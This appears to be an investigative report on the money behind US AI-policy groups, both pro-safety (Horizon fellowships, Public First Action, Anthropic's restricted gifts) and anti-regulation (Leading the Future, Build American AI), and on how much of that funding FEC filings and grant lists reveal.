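Tallinn's list sometimes shows more than a tax return would. In 2025 it recorded $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, and listed the Hack Foundation as the charity that received the money. Small projects often use another charity this way to accept tax-deductible gifts. A funder's tax return might show only a grant to the Hack Foundation, without identifying the project it was for.

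Intermediaries on the donor's side can also obscure where money comes from. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $538,000 of Tallinn's money for the AI Objectives Institute. Kindora, a grants database, lists a grant of exactly that amount to the institute from Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on other people's donations. The entry gives the purpose only as "fund charitable activities". The matching sums suggest that this was Tallinn's money, but a reader of the return could not have known that without his list.

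Even a published list of grants may not show who ultimately receives the money from a general gift to a regranter. Tallinn gave Longview $700,000 in 2024 for general support, and Longview's US charity has made grants to Horizon, according to Siviq. Neither record shows whether any of Tallinn's money reached Horizon.

The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, got most of its endowment from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An endowed charity can campaign and make grants for years without raising more money. The institute's later tax returns show where the money goes, but a reader has to go back to 2021, and look outside that year's return, to learn who gave it.

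Even when a donor is publicly known, the people who choose the grants can be anonymous. Tallinn's Initiative Committee, which made the two $1 million gifts, includes two to five anonymous voters at a time who can approve or reject a grant.

Coefficient's own entries may also become less informative. For most of its history, readers could assume its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. It now wants to work with more donors, and Semafor reports that it is a favourite of Anthropic executives and is expected to be one of the two main channels for new philanthropy from AI wealth. An entry naming only Coefficient would not show whether a grant came from the Facebook fortune or from people who made their money at an AI company.

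### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows to Open Philanthropy. Horizon had placed fellows with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

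Politico relied on interviews and material that Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, had put online. Horizon's website listed fellows' biographies and placements. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives showed at least two fellows in the room.

These records are strong evidence of who paid and where the fellows worked, but the evidence that the money changed policy is weaker. An Open Philanthropy page said that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation", and critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Critics also thought that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million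 in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. But these placements and possible motives do not show that a fellow altered a bill, and several congressional offices said that members or senior staff directed the work.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that the funder wanted to profit, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the biggest companies most. Politico also found a planning document from August 2022 that complicated the denials. Under the plan, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's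 interest in catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

Levine declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's funding it still provided. Part of the answer is now available in tax returns, which show that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the year the article appeared.

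David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to its funder. Four days after the Politico article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described the funder as left-wing and its network as "vast". Two of the senators Politico named were Republicans.

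### The charge of a billionaire-funded campaign

In 2025, the main accusation against AI safety groups came from people who wanted less regulation. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

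The following month, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

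The records support much of what Weiss-Blatt found about the money. A few donors provide most of it, and a total above $1 billion is plausible given that Coefficient alone published $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025. Weiss-Blatt also calls the movement "top down", which is partly true. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon, and Tallinn's Initiative Committee approaches groups itself, sometimes with projects it wants them to carry out.

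The records do not support Sacks's claim that the money bought a propaganda campaign. Much of it pays for technical research. For example, Open Philanthropy lists $1.6 million for Timaeus, a research organisation, and $100,000 for a course at Berkeley on testing AI systems for weaknesses. Groups set up to lobby can be far smaller than the headline figure suggests. The CAIS Action Fund, for instance, spent $2.4 million in 2024.

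The grant lists also show little sign that donors tell these groups what to say. Most of Tallinn's grants are for "general support", which the recipient can spend as it chooses. A group that hopes for another grant may still avoid displeasing its funder, so this doesn't prove independence. But the recipients have quite different aims. The Survival and Flourishing Fund list for 2026 shows $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The same list includes grants to the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Family Studies, both on the political right.

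Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, and the poll does not show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the risks the billionaires emphasise.

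In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and little of it to public argument. If he is right, Sacks was looking for the network's influence in the wrong place. But his account also gives some support to the critics who told Politico that this influence on policy was hard to see.

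### Did publishing the grants help?

Publishing grants gave critics useful material. Politico used Open Philanthropy's and Horizon's own web pages, and in 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited the same seed grant. Some of this information would have become public anyway, because Good Ventures' grants would still have appeared on its tax return and Horizon had its own reasons to advertise its fellows. For the foundation's grants, publication mostly meant that critics learned of them sooner and with more explanation. Tallinn gave up more privacy, because no tax return would have revealed his personal gifts.

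Publishing the grants did not prevent accusations of secrecy either. A congressional aide who met a Horizon fellow would hear Horizon's name but would have to look up who funded it. Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and an entry in a funder's database does not ensure that lawmakers know who the funder is.

The groups benefited mainly because other people could check the accusations. Anyone can now use the lists to see how much went to laboratories, universities and conservative think tanks, or how often a donor attached no conditions. Claims about money that came through a donor-advised fund or an unannounced gift are much harder to answer, even when they are false.

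## How much of the money behind Public First Action can be seen?

Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network, does not publish a list of its donors. The only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which announced its gifts and says the nonprofit cannot use them to influence elections. Yet the nonprofit is also the largest funder of the network's three super PACs. Their FEC reports show how much it gave them, but not where it got the money.

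### What the super PACs reported

Public First Action had given its super PACs about $24.3 million by 30 September 2026. Koltai's investigation for the research group Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), found $1 million to the Public First super PAC, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values. The donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) add up to the same sums.

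These transfers are easy to undercount. Transformer's lists use the names in the filings, so the nonprofit appears twice for each of the two larger recipients, once as "Public First Action" and once with "Inc" at the end. A reader who noticed only the first entry for Jobs and Democracy would miss $2.65 million. The filings' summary pages can also mislead. Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to 3 June, shows $461,000 in contributions for the year, but lists the nonprofit's $4.87 million separately under "other federal receipts", for which the form gives dividends and interest as examples.

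| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $1.00 million | | $3.91 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.24 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| Total to 30 September 2026 | $24.34 million | $4.35 million | $4.31 million |

The middle column shows money that moved within the network, so adding up what each super PAC raised would count that money twice. Excluding these transfers, the three super PACs had received about $28.7 million, 85% of it from the nonprofit. The table leaves out gifts from the weeks around the election, which super PACs had to report on 22 October and 3 December.

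Transformer's total for Jobs and Democracy is also about $1 million higher than the sum of contributions from its ten largest donors. Part of the gap may be a refund. The committee's treasurer told the FEC in Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) that an advertising firm had returned a payment in full and that the committee had recorded the money as a receipt in its report.

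By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million on independent expenditures, including $15 million to support Alex Bores, an advocate of AI safety rules who ran for a House seat in Manhattan and lost the June primary. Citation Needed puts the spending on Bores at $13.2 million. Spending after the primary is unlikely to explain the difference, but errors in the filings might. The treasurer wrote that the FEC's software kept the refunded advertisement in the quarterly report even after the committee had reduced the entry to zero in an amended 24-hour report. The FEC had also questioned the timing of the committee's 48-hour reports, and the treasurer replied that the committee had tightened its procedures.

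### The named donors

Individuals gave the three super PACs about $4.3 million directly, including about $3.4 million from Anthropic employees. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May 2026, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The same report lists four other large gifts from Anthropic staff in June: $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, $400,000 from Jan Leike and $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs.

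The largest donor from outside the company was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000, and Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $100,000, split between two of the super PACs. Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, gave $5,000.

These are personal gifts, so the ban on contributions by federal contractors does not apply to them. The super PAC can spend them on campaigns for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Trackers can make personal gifts look like company money. Citation Needed, for example, groups donors by employer and shows $3,154,900 beside "Anthropic PBC", although all of it came from six employees, including Amodei.

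The donors' names came out three weeks after New York's primary, because Public First files quarterly and submitted its report for April to June on the night of 15 July. By then it had transferred $3.3 million, including $2 million to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June, 11 days before the vote. If Amodei had given his $1 million directly to Jobs and Democracy, New Yorkers could have learned of it before they voted, because that committee filed a pre-primary report covering 1 April to 3 June. Lofgren, Kravec, Leike and Joseph gave after 3 June, so that report would not have included their gifts even if they had given directly.

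A super PAC's report also shows only contributions to that super PAC. Any of these donors could have given more money to Public First Action itself, and the FEC reports would not show it.

### How Anthropic's restriction came out

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, so the company could not give to super PACs. On 25 November, before Anthropic had given any money, the New York Times reported that senior employees were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and that its executives would probably give to Brad Carson's new network.

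The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how the company might get around the ban by giving anonymously to the nonprofit, which could then fund a super PAC in its own name. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the paper that earmarking such a gift for the super PAC would be illegal. But he said the FEC tended to "look the other way", and that none of his complaints about indirect gifts by contractors had led to enforcement. Contractors that break the ban openly have paid modest fines. For example, the FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC in the 2020 elections.

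Neither Carson nor a spokesperson would commit to refusing money from Anthropic when the paper asked. Anthropic did not respond when asked whether it would donate. Explaining the network's purpose, Carson said he had talked to donors inside and outside the industry about the need to check the "unmatched election spending" of those who opposed AI safeguards.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. In the announcement, it said the nonprofit would support public education about AI, and mentioned no limit on how the money could be used. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. A reader who knew about the Leading the Future network could easily conclude that Anthropic was paying for a rival election campaign.

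Many journalists, including some at Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer, assumed that Anthropic's donations would reach the super PACs, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action said otherwise for two months.

In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the contractor ban. A spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections" and had given it only to support the nonprofit's education and policy work. A 501(c)(4) may take a contractor's money for such work, so the restriction resolved the legal question. It also meant that the network had much less to spend on elections than the coverage had suggested.

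Anthropic stated the terms publicly when it gave another $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) said that the capabilities of its latest models had strengthened the case for regulation, and that neither gift could pay for attempts to influence federal, state or local elections. This restriction is broader than the one the spokesperson described in April, which covered only federal elections. Both statements are the company's summaries of the terms, and neither defines what counts as influencing an election.

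The definition matters because an advertisement can help a candidate without telling anyone how to vote. In the spring, Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. Transformer points out that the IRS might not count this as campaigning. If the gift agreement uses a similar test, the nonprofit could have paid for the advertisement with Anthropic's money, but whether it did is not public.

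Some later accounts still treat the company's gifts as election money. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center included Anthropic among the donors behind "an open effort to elect candidates". Citation Needed's page on the network says Anthropic is its chief funder. That may be true of the nonprofit, but it is wrong for the super PACs if the nonprofit has kept to Anthropic's terms.

### Whose money reached the super PACs?

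If Public First Action has kept to those terms, none of the $24.3 million came from Anthropic. No public record shows who supplied it.

In late April, Transformer calculated that the nonprofit had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic whom the network had not named. Citation Needed's list of dated transfers shows that the nonprofit gave $50,000 on 24 December 2025, $5.5 million in six payments between 17 and 24 February 2026, and another $3 million on 16 April. It gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

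The nonprofit's fundraising statements give a rough idea of how much other money it had. In February, Carson told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer, nor did he say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections. In April, Carson told Axios that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand.

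On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous 10 days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. On those figures, other donors had given at least $60 million. If the total included gifts that individuals made directly to the super PACs, subtracting those gifts leaves about $56 million.

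The nonprofit therefore appears to have had more than twice as much money from other donors as it passed to its super PACs. This makes Anthropic's account plausible, since Public First Action could have made every transfer without using the company's gifts. It also means that undisclosed donors had given more by midsummer than Anthropic has given in total. However, the $80 million is the group's own figure and can't be confirmed from the super PACs' reports.

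The nonprofit's tax return for 2026, probably due in 2027, will show its total income and the size of each large donor's gifts, but not the donors' names. Anthropic's $40 million should be easy to recognise, and readers will be able to see whether the rest came mainly from two or three people or from several dozen.

The super PACs' reports list only the nonprofit as the source of the transfers. That is lawful if the donors gave without conditions, so the reports are not evidence of a violation.

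### Does a restricted gift free up other money?

Anthropic's gifts could have increased the network's election spending even if none of the company's money went to a super PAC. Suppose the Sensible Technology Alliance, the invented 501(c)(4), plans to spend $10 million of its general donations on issue ads. A company then gives it $10 million restricted to issue ads. The Alliance can pay for the ads with the company's gift and send the general donations to a super PAC, which increases its election spending by $10 million without violating the restriction.

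The tax rules can add to this effect. By custom, a 501(c)(4) keeps its election spending below half of its total spending, so money it spends on education raises the limit on its election spending. If other donors give the Alliance $30 million without conditions and it spends everything it receives, it can put just under $15 million into elections. If a company adds $20 million for education, total spending rises to $50 million and the election limit to just under $25 million, all of which can come from the other donors.

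More generally, let U be the unrestricted money and R the restricted gift. If the nonprofit spends both in full, it can spend at most U or half of (U + R) on elections, whichever is smaller. Each restricted dollar therefore raises this limit by 50 cents until R equals U. The nonprofit can then spend all its unrestricted money on elections, so a larger restricted gift doesn't raise the limit further.

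Anthropic's gifts would have had this second effect only if Public First Action was close to its limit. The table shows how much the nonprofit would have to spend in total to keep its $24.3 million in transfers within different limits. It assumes that other donors gave $60 million and Anthropic $40 million, and that the nonprofit spends it all in one year.

| Limit on election spending | Total spending needed | Could other donors' $60 million cover it? | Could $100 million cover it? |
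|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | $61 million | Just short | Yes |
| 30% | $81 million | No | Yes |
| 20% | $122 million | No | No |

Under the customary limit, the nonprofit did not need Anthropic's money to make these transfers lawful. But the IRS has argued in court for a limit well below 49%, without naming a figure, so a cautious nonprofit might plan for 30% or 40%. Under a limit that low, some of the transfers would have been lawful only because of Anthropic's gifts. The same would be true if Public First Action had saved much of the other donors' money, because the limit is a share of what an organisation spends, not of what it raises. Any of its own advertisements that the IRS classed as campaigning would also count towards the limit.

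The transfer dates fit the idea that Anthropic's gift freed up other money. Public First Action sent its super PACs $5.5 million five to 12 days after Anthropic announced its first $20 million. But the nonprofit had reason to send money in February anyway, because Defending Our Values backed candidates in Texas's 3 March primary.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's gifts replaced money that the nonprofit would otherwise have spent on education. Some donors may have wanted to pay for elections from the start, so their money would have gone to the super PACs whatever Anthropic did. The gift may also have helped raise more unrestricted money. Transformer suggested in April that the publicity could have attracted other donors, many of whom would have believed, like the press, that Anthropic was paying for campaigns.

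The restriction still limited the network, because the nonprofit could never put more into elections than other donors had given it. At the end of June, the network's three super PACs had about $1.8 million between them, while the Leading the Future super PAC had $31 million. Transformer had wondered whether the network was a "paper tiger" when it learned of the restriction. That now looks too strong, because the network's super PACs had made $26.4 million of independent expenditures by 1 December. Without the restriction, however, Public First Action could have drawn on another $40 million.

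None of this would breach the contractor ban by itself, because other donors remain free to fund election spending. It would be different if Anthropic had given on the understanding that the nonprofit would use the gift to free up other donors' money for the super PACs, but there is no public evidence of such an arrangement.

### The charge of inconsistency

Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open, and lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. In April, Transformer called it ironic that the group was sending money from anonymous donors to super PACs, which otherwise have to name their funders. It added that many people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities, from which the super PACs' named donors came, highly value openness. At the time, Public First Action was the only one of the new AI-policy nonprofits passing money to super PACs in this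 way.

The group declined to comment on its donors, as a matter of general policy. Cohen, then the largest named donor, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Asked why he had given to the super PAC rather than the nonprofit, he said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, particularly Leading the Future's.

Cohen is right that the practice is common, and Transformer agreed, but that does not answer the charge that the group's conduct did not match its principles. A better defence is that a group can consistently want safety tests published and donors' names kept private, because the two kinds of openness serve different purposes. As Transformer itself pointed out, openness about powerful AI models lets the public judge whether they are dangerous, while openness about political donations helps prevent corruption and tells voters who is trying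 to influence them.

That defence works well for a donor who pays for research or a poll, but it is weaker for the $24.3 million that went to super PACs, because the donors of that money were helping to decide who represents other people in Congress. Public First Action also asks voters to consider who is paying for the other side. Rivera-Rodriguez told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election. Voters can judge that accusation by looking up who funded the Leading the Future super PAC, but they cannot look up who provided most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy.

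Anthropic's restriction raises a similar problem, and donor privacy is no defence here because the company had already named itself as a donor. Either Anthropic or the nonprofit could have corrected the press in February without identifying anyone else. The nonprofit could also tell voters more about the remaining money without naming its donors. For example, it could say how many people supplied the money for the super PAC transfers and whether any of them work for, or own shares in, an AI company.

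## How much of the money against stricter AI rules can be seen?

Four people, all named in FEC records, gave almost all the money in the Leading the Future network's super PACs. The public can see what Leading the Future gave the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, but not who else funds it. Even when a donor is named, people disagree about whose money it was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, but many people in Washington treat the gift as OpenAI's.

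### The donors

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 22 August 2025, three days before the network went public. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the same amount on 12 September. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026, according to Citation Needed, bringing the four donors' total to $75 million.

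The four large donors gave about 99% of the listed money. Among the other donors, Ron Conway, the investor who had broken with Fairshake, gave $500,000 in October 2025. Citation Needed attributes another $250,000 to a technology company and $100,000 to an AI company.

Critics sometimes credit the wrong people. *Bleeding the Future*, the website of the ChatGPT boycott campaign QuitGPT, claims that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC Leading the Future. It mentions Palantir, a data-analysis company, because it counts the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the people behind the super PAC. Citation Needed's list leaves at most $350,000 for all donors other than Conway and the four large ones, Lonsdale included, though he may have helped in other ways.

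Andreessen and Horowitz gave their $50 million in their own names, but reporters usually describe it as their firm's money. This has caused little argument because the firm has openly backed the network from the start.

### What donors promised and what arrived

Leading the Future launched as a $100 million effort. The next day, Moore wrote that it had "amassed" that sum from backers such as Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI. By then it had received only the first $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and nothing from the Brockmans, so most of the $100 million had been promised but not given. In early December 2026, the gifts listed by Citation Needed totaled about $76 million.

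Part of the shortfall is money that the Brockmans decided not to give. Leading the Future had said the couple would donate $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told the New York Times to expect the second half by the end of March, but the money never came. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the message only on 30 September, when the Times reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). A careful reader of FEC reports could have noticed months earlier that the money was missing, but could not have known whether the Brockmans had changed their minds or were just late.

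Even accounts based on filings can get the total wrong. Koltai writes that FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, and that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. That would leave about $73 million, but the whole network reported only $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A total raised of about $75 million fits that balance much better. The extra $50 million is exactly what Andreessen and Horowitz gave, so Koltai may have counted their gifts once under the firm's name and again under their own.

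### From the donors to the advertisements

Leading the Future mostly funds other super PACs. Of the $52 million it had paid out by the start of November 2026, it gave $20 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm. It made half of these transfers between April and June and had $31.5 million left at the end of that quarter, Axios reports.

By early December, Think Big had made $18.7 million in independent expenditures and American Mission $16.3 million. Think Big spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom the Public First network supported. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Subtracting Think Big's share leaves $13.1 million for the Public First network, which supports Citation Needed's figure of $13.2 million over Transformer's $15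 million.

The network spent much less on the general election, about $7.4 million by 26 October. It also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes the recipients harder to identify but does not affect what is known about donors.

A New Yorker who saw a Think Big advertisement against Bores could trace its funding to Leading the Future, and from there to the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz. Most of the money behind a Jobs and Democracy advertisement for Bores could be traced only as far as Public First Action, a nonprofit. By 30 September, that nonprofit had supplied 85% of the outside money in the Public First super PACs. Named donors supplied at least 94% of the outside money in the Leading the Future super PACs, and probably all of it. The exact share is uncertain because Citation Needed's list of donors and its total for the network differ by about $5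 million. The tracker may have counted one of Leading the Future's transfers to Think Big as new money.

The two networks contain the same kinds of organisation, so the difference in how much of their funding can be seen depends on which kind receives the money first. Leading the Future's large donors gave to a super PAC, while most of Public First's election money went first to a 501(c)(4).

Leading the Future's donors had a practical reason to choose a super PAC, because a 501(c)(4) that put $75 million into campaigns would, by custom, have to spend more than that on other work. Their choice therefore does not mean that they care more about openness.

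The network's newest super PAC, Building the Future, could be harder to trace. In early December Citation Needed still listed no money raised by it, although the reports due on 22 October and 3 December had to name its donors up to late November. If Leading the Future funded it, its money can be traced to the same few people. But Build American AI, a nonprofit, announced the super PAC, and if the nonprofit also funded it, the reports would show only the nonprofit's name, as they do for Public First Action.

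### Who funds Build American AI?

Leading the Future funds Build American AI, but it cannot have supplied all the money the nonprofit says it has. In early September 2026, the nonprofit said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, beginning in three battleground states, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). Apart from its transfers to Think Big and American Mission, Leading the Future had paid out only about $12 million by November, for everything from staff to grants. Even if all of that had gone to Build American AI, most of the $50 million would have to come from somewhere else.

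Build American AI may not have received all of the $50 million by September. The figure is its own, and the Brockmans' second gift shows how far a donor's payment can differ from the sum promised. Leading the Future could also have planned to send more later, although it had only about $23 million left. If Build American AI already had the $50 million in September, most of it came from donors the public can't identify.

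If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its tax return for 2025 was due no later than 16 November 2026. The return should show the size of each large gift that year, but not who made it. The $50 million announced in September should not appear until the next return, in 2027.

Moore describes Build American AI as backed by Andreessen and Brockman, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to it. Both statements can be true, because the Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. Some of their money may therefore have reached the nonprofit indirectly.

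### Was Brockman's gift really OpenAI's?

The FEC entries list Greg and Anna Brockman, not OpenAI, as the donors. No one has produced evidence that the company supplied the money, which would have made the gift an illegal contribution in another person's name. The entries don't show why the Brockmans gave or who advised them.

OpenAI has denied a connection several times. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a spokesperson told WIRED in May 2026 that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had provided no "funding or any other support". On 1 June, OpenAI said in a post that the Brockmans' involvement was personal, that the company did not direct Leading the Future and had no view into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

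The post followed pressure from employees. In May, some had asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff on the day it came out.

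FEC records support OpenAI's claim that it did not fund the super PACs, but no public record can confirm that it gave nothing to Build American AI. Its claim that it does not direct the network is even harder to check, because donors and advisers can influence a group without that influence appearing in any filing.

#### Lehane's part in the founding

Lehane helped create the network. The Wall Street Journal reported that he, Brockman and Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policy. WIRED later wrote that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. Transformer reports that he and others advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI.

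OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was being set up but says he has no involvement now. Lehane told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its launch and had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". He also told reporters that he disliked some of the group's activities.

This makes the May statement about "any other support" look too broad. OpenAI could argue that Lehane's advice was not support from the company, but he was its head of global affairs and the network would work on AI policy. His role in founding the network does not show that OpenAI controls it today.

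Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Josh Vlasto as one of the network's leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence that it is true. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, points out that Lehane and Vlasto worked closely on Fairshake. That makes the story more plausible, though Encode opposes the network on AI policy.

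#### The Leamer text

Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, provided the strongest evidence against OpenAI's account. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded him for "this project" and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the network's leaders divided their work, he said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. He added that the two men ran Leading the Future, which funded his group.

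After Transformer asked for comment, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that neither the group nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. Hunt also said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations.

Leamer ought to know who funds the organisation he runs, and he wrote the first text a month before OpenAI published its post, so he was not responding to it. But his texts are not payment records. He might have meant that OpenAI gave directly to Build American AI, in which case the denials are false, or he might have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman.

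His later explanation makes it more likely that he was using shorthand. He said the money came to his group through Leading the Future. That group's only large donors with a tie to OpenAI are the Brockmans. Others group the donors in the same way. Citation Needed, for example, lists an AI company as having given $25 million, the amount the Brockmans gave. In July, Stan (2026) described the super PACs as "backed by OpenAI and a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

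Build American AI's tax return could help clarify which donors Leamer meant. If it shows one very large gift, about the size of the one Leading the Future reported giving, Leamer was probably talking about the super PAC's donors. Several large gifts would suggest that other funders gave to the nonprofit directly, although the return would not show whether OpenAI was one of them.

The shorthand explanation wouldn't account for Leamer's remark that the funders "have a say". Brockman could have influenced the network through a personal gift, and Leamer might have seen that as OpenAI's influence. Hunt's denial contradicts Leamer on this point too, and no public document shows who is right.

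#### Changes in policy

Transformer found that the network's positions had moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but later dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal rules that would override state laws.

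The timing is consistent with OpenAI influencing the network, but both may have been reacting to the same public opposition to AI. If the network simply followed its funders, it's unclear why it would follow OpenAI rather than Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given twice as much as the Brockmans. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both state bills.

#### Brockman's reasons

Brockman's statements make it hard to separate the gift from the company. He told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. In June he told staff that he had no plans to give more and that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, has argued that a donation in a "personal capacity" lets a company disown an executive's gift when it causes trouble and take credit for it when that is useful.

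Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If Kasten is right, the gift brought OpenAI some political influence and some blame, whether or not it asked for the influence. This is one person's account of many conversations, so it is better evidence of Leading the Future's reputation than of who runs it.

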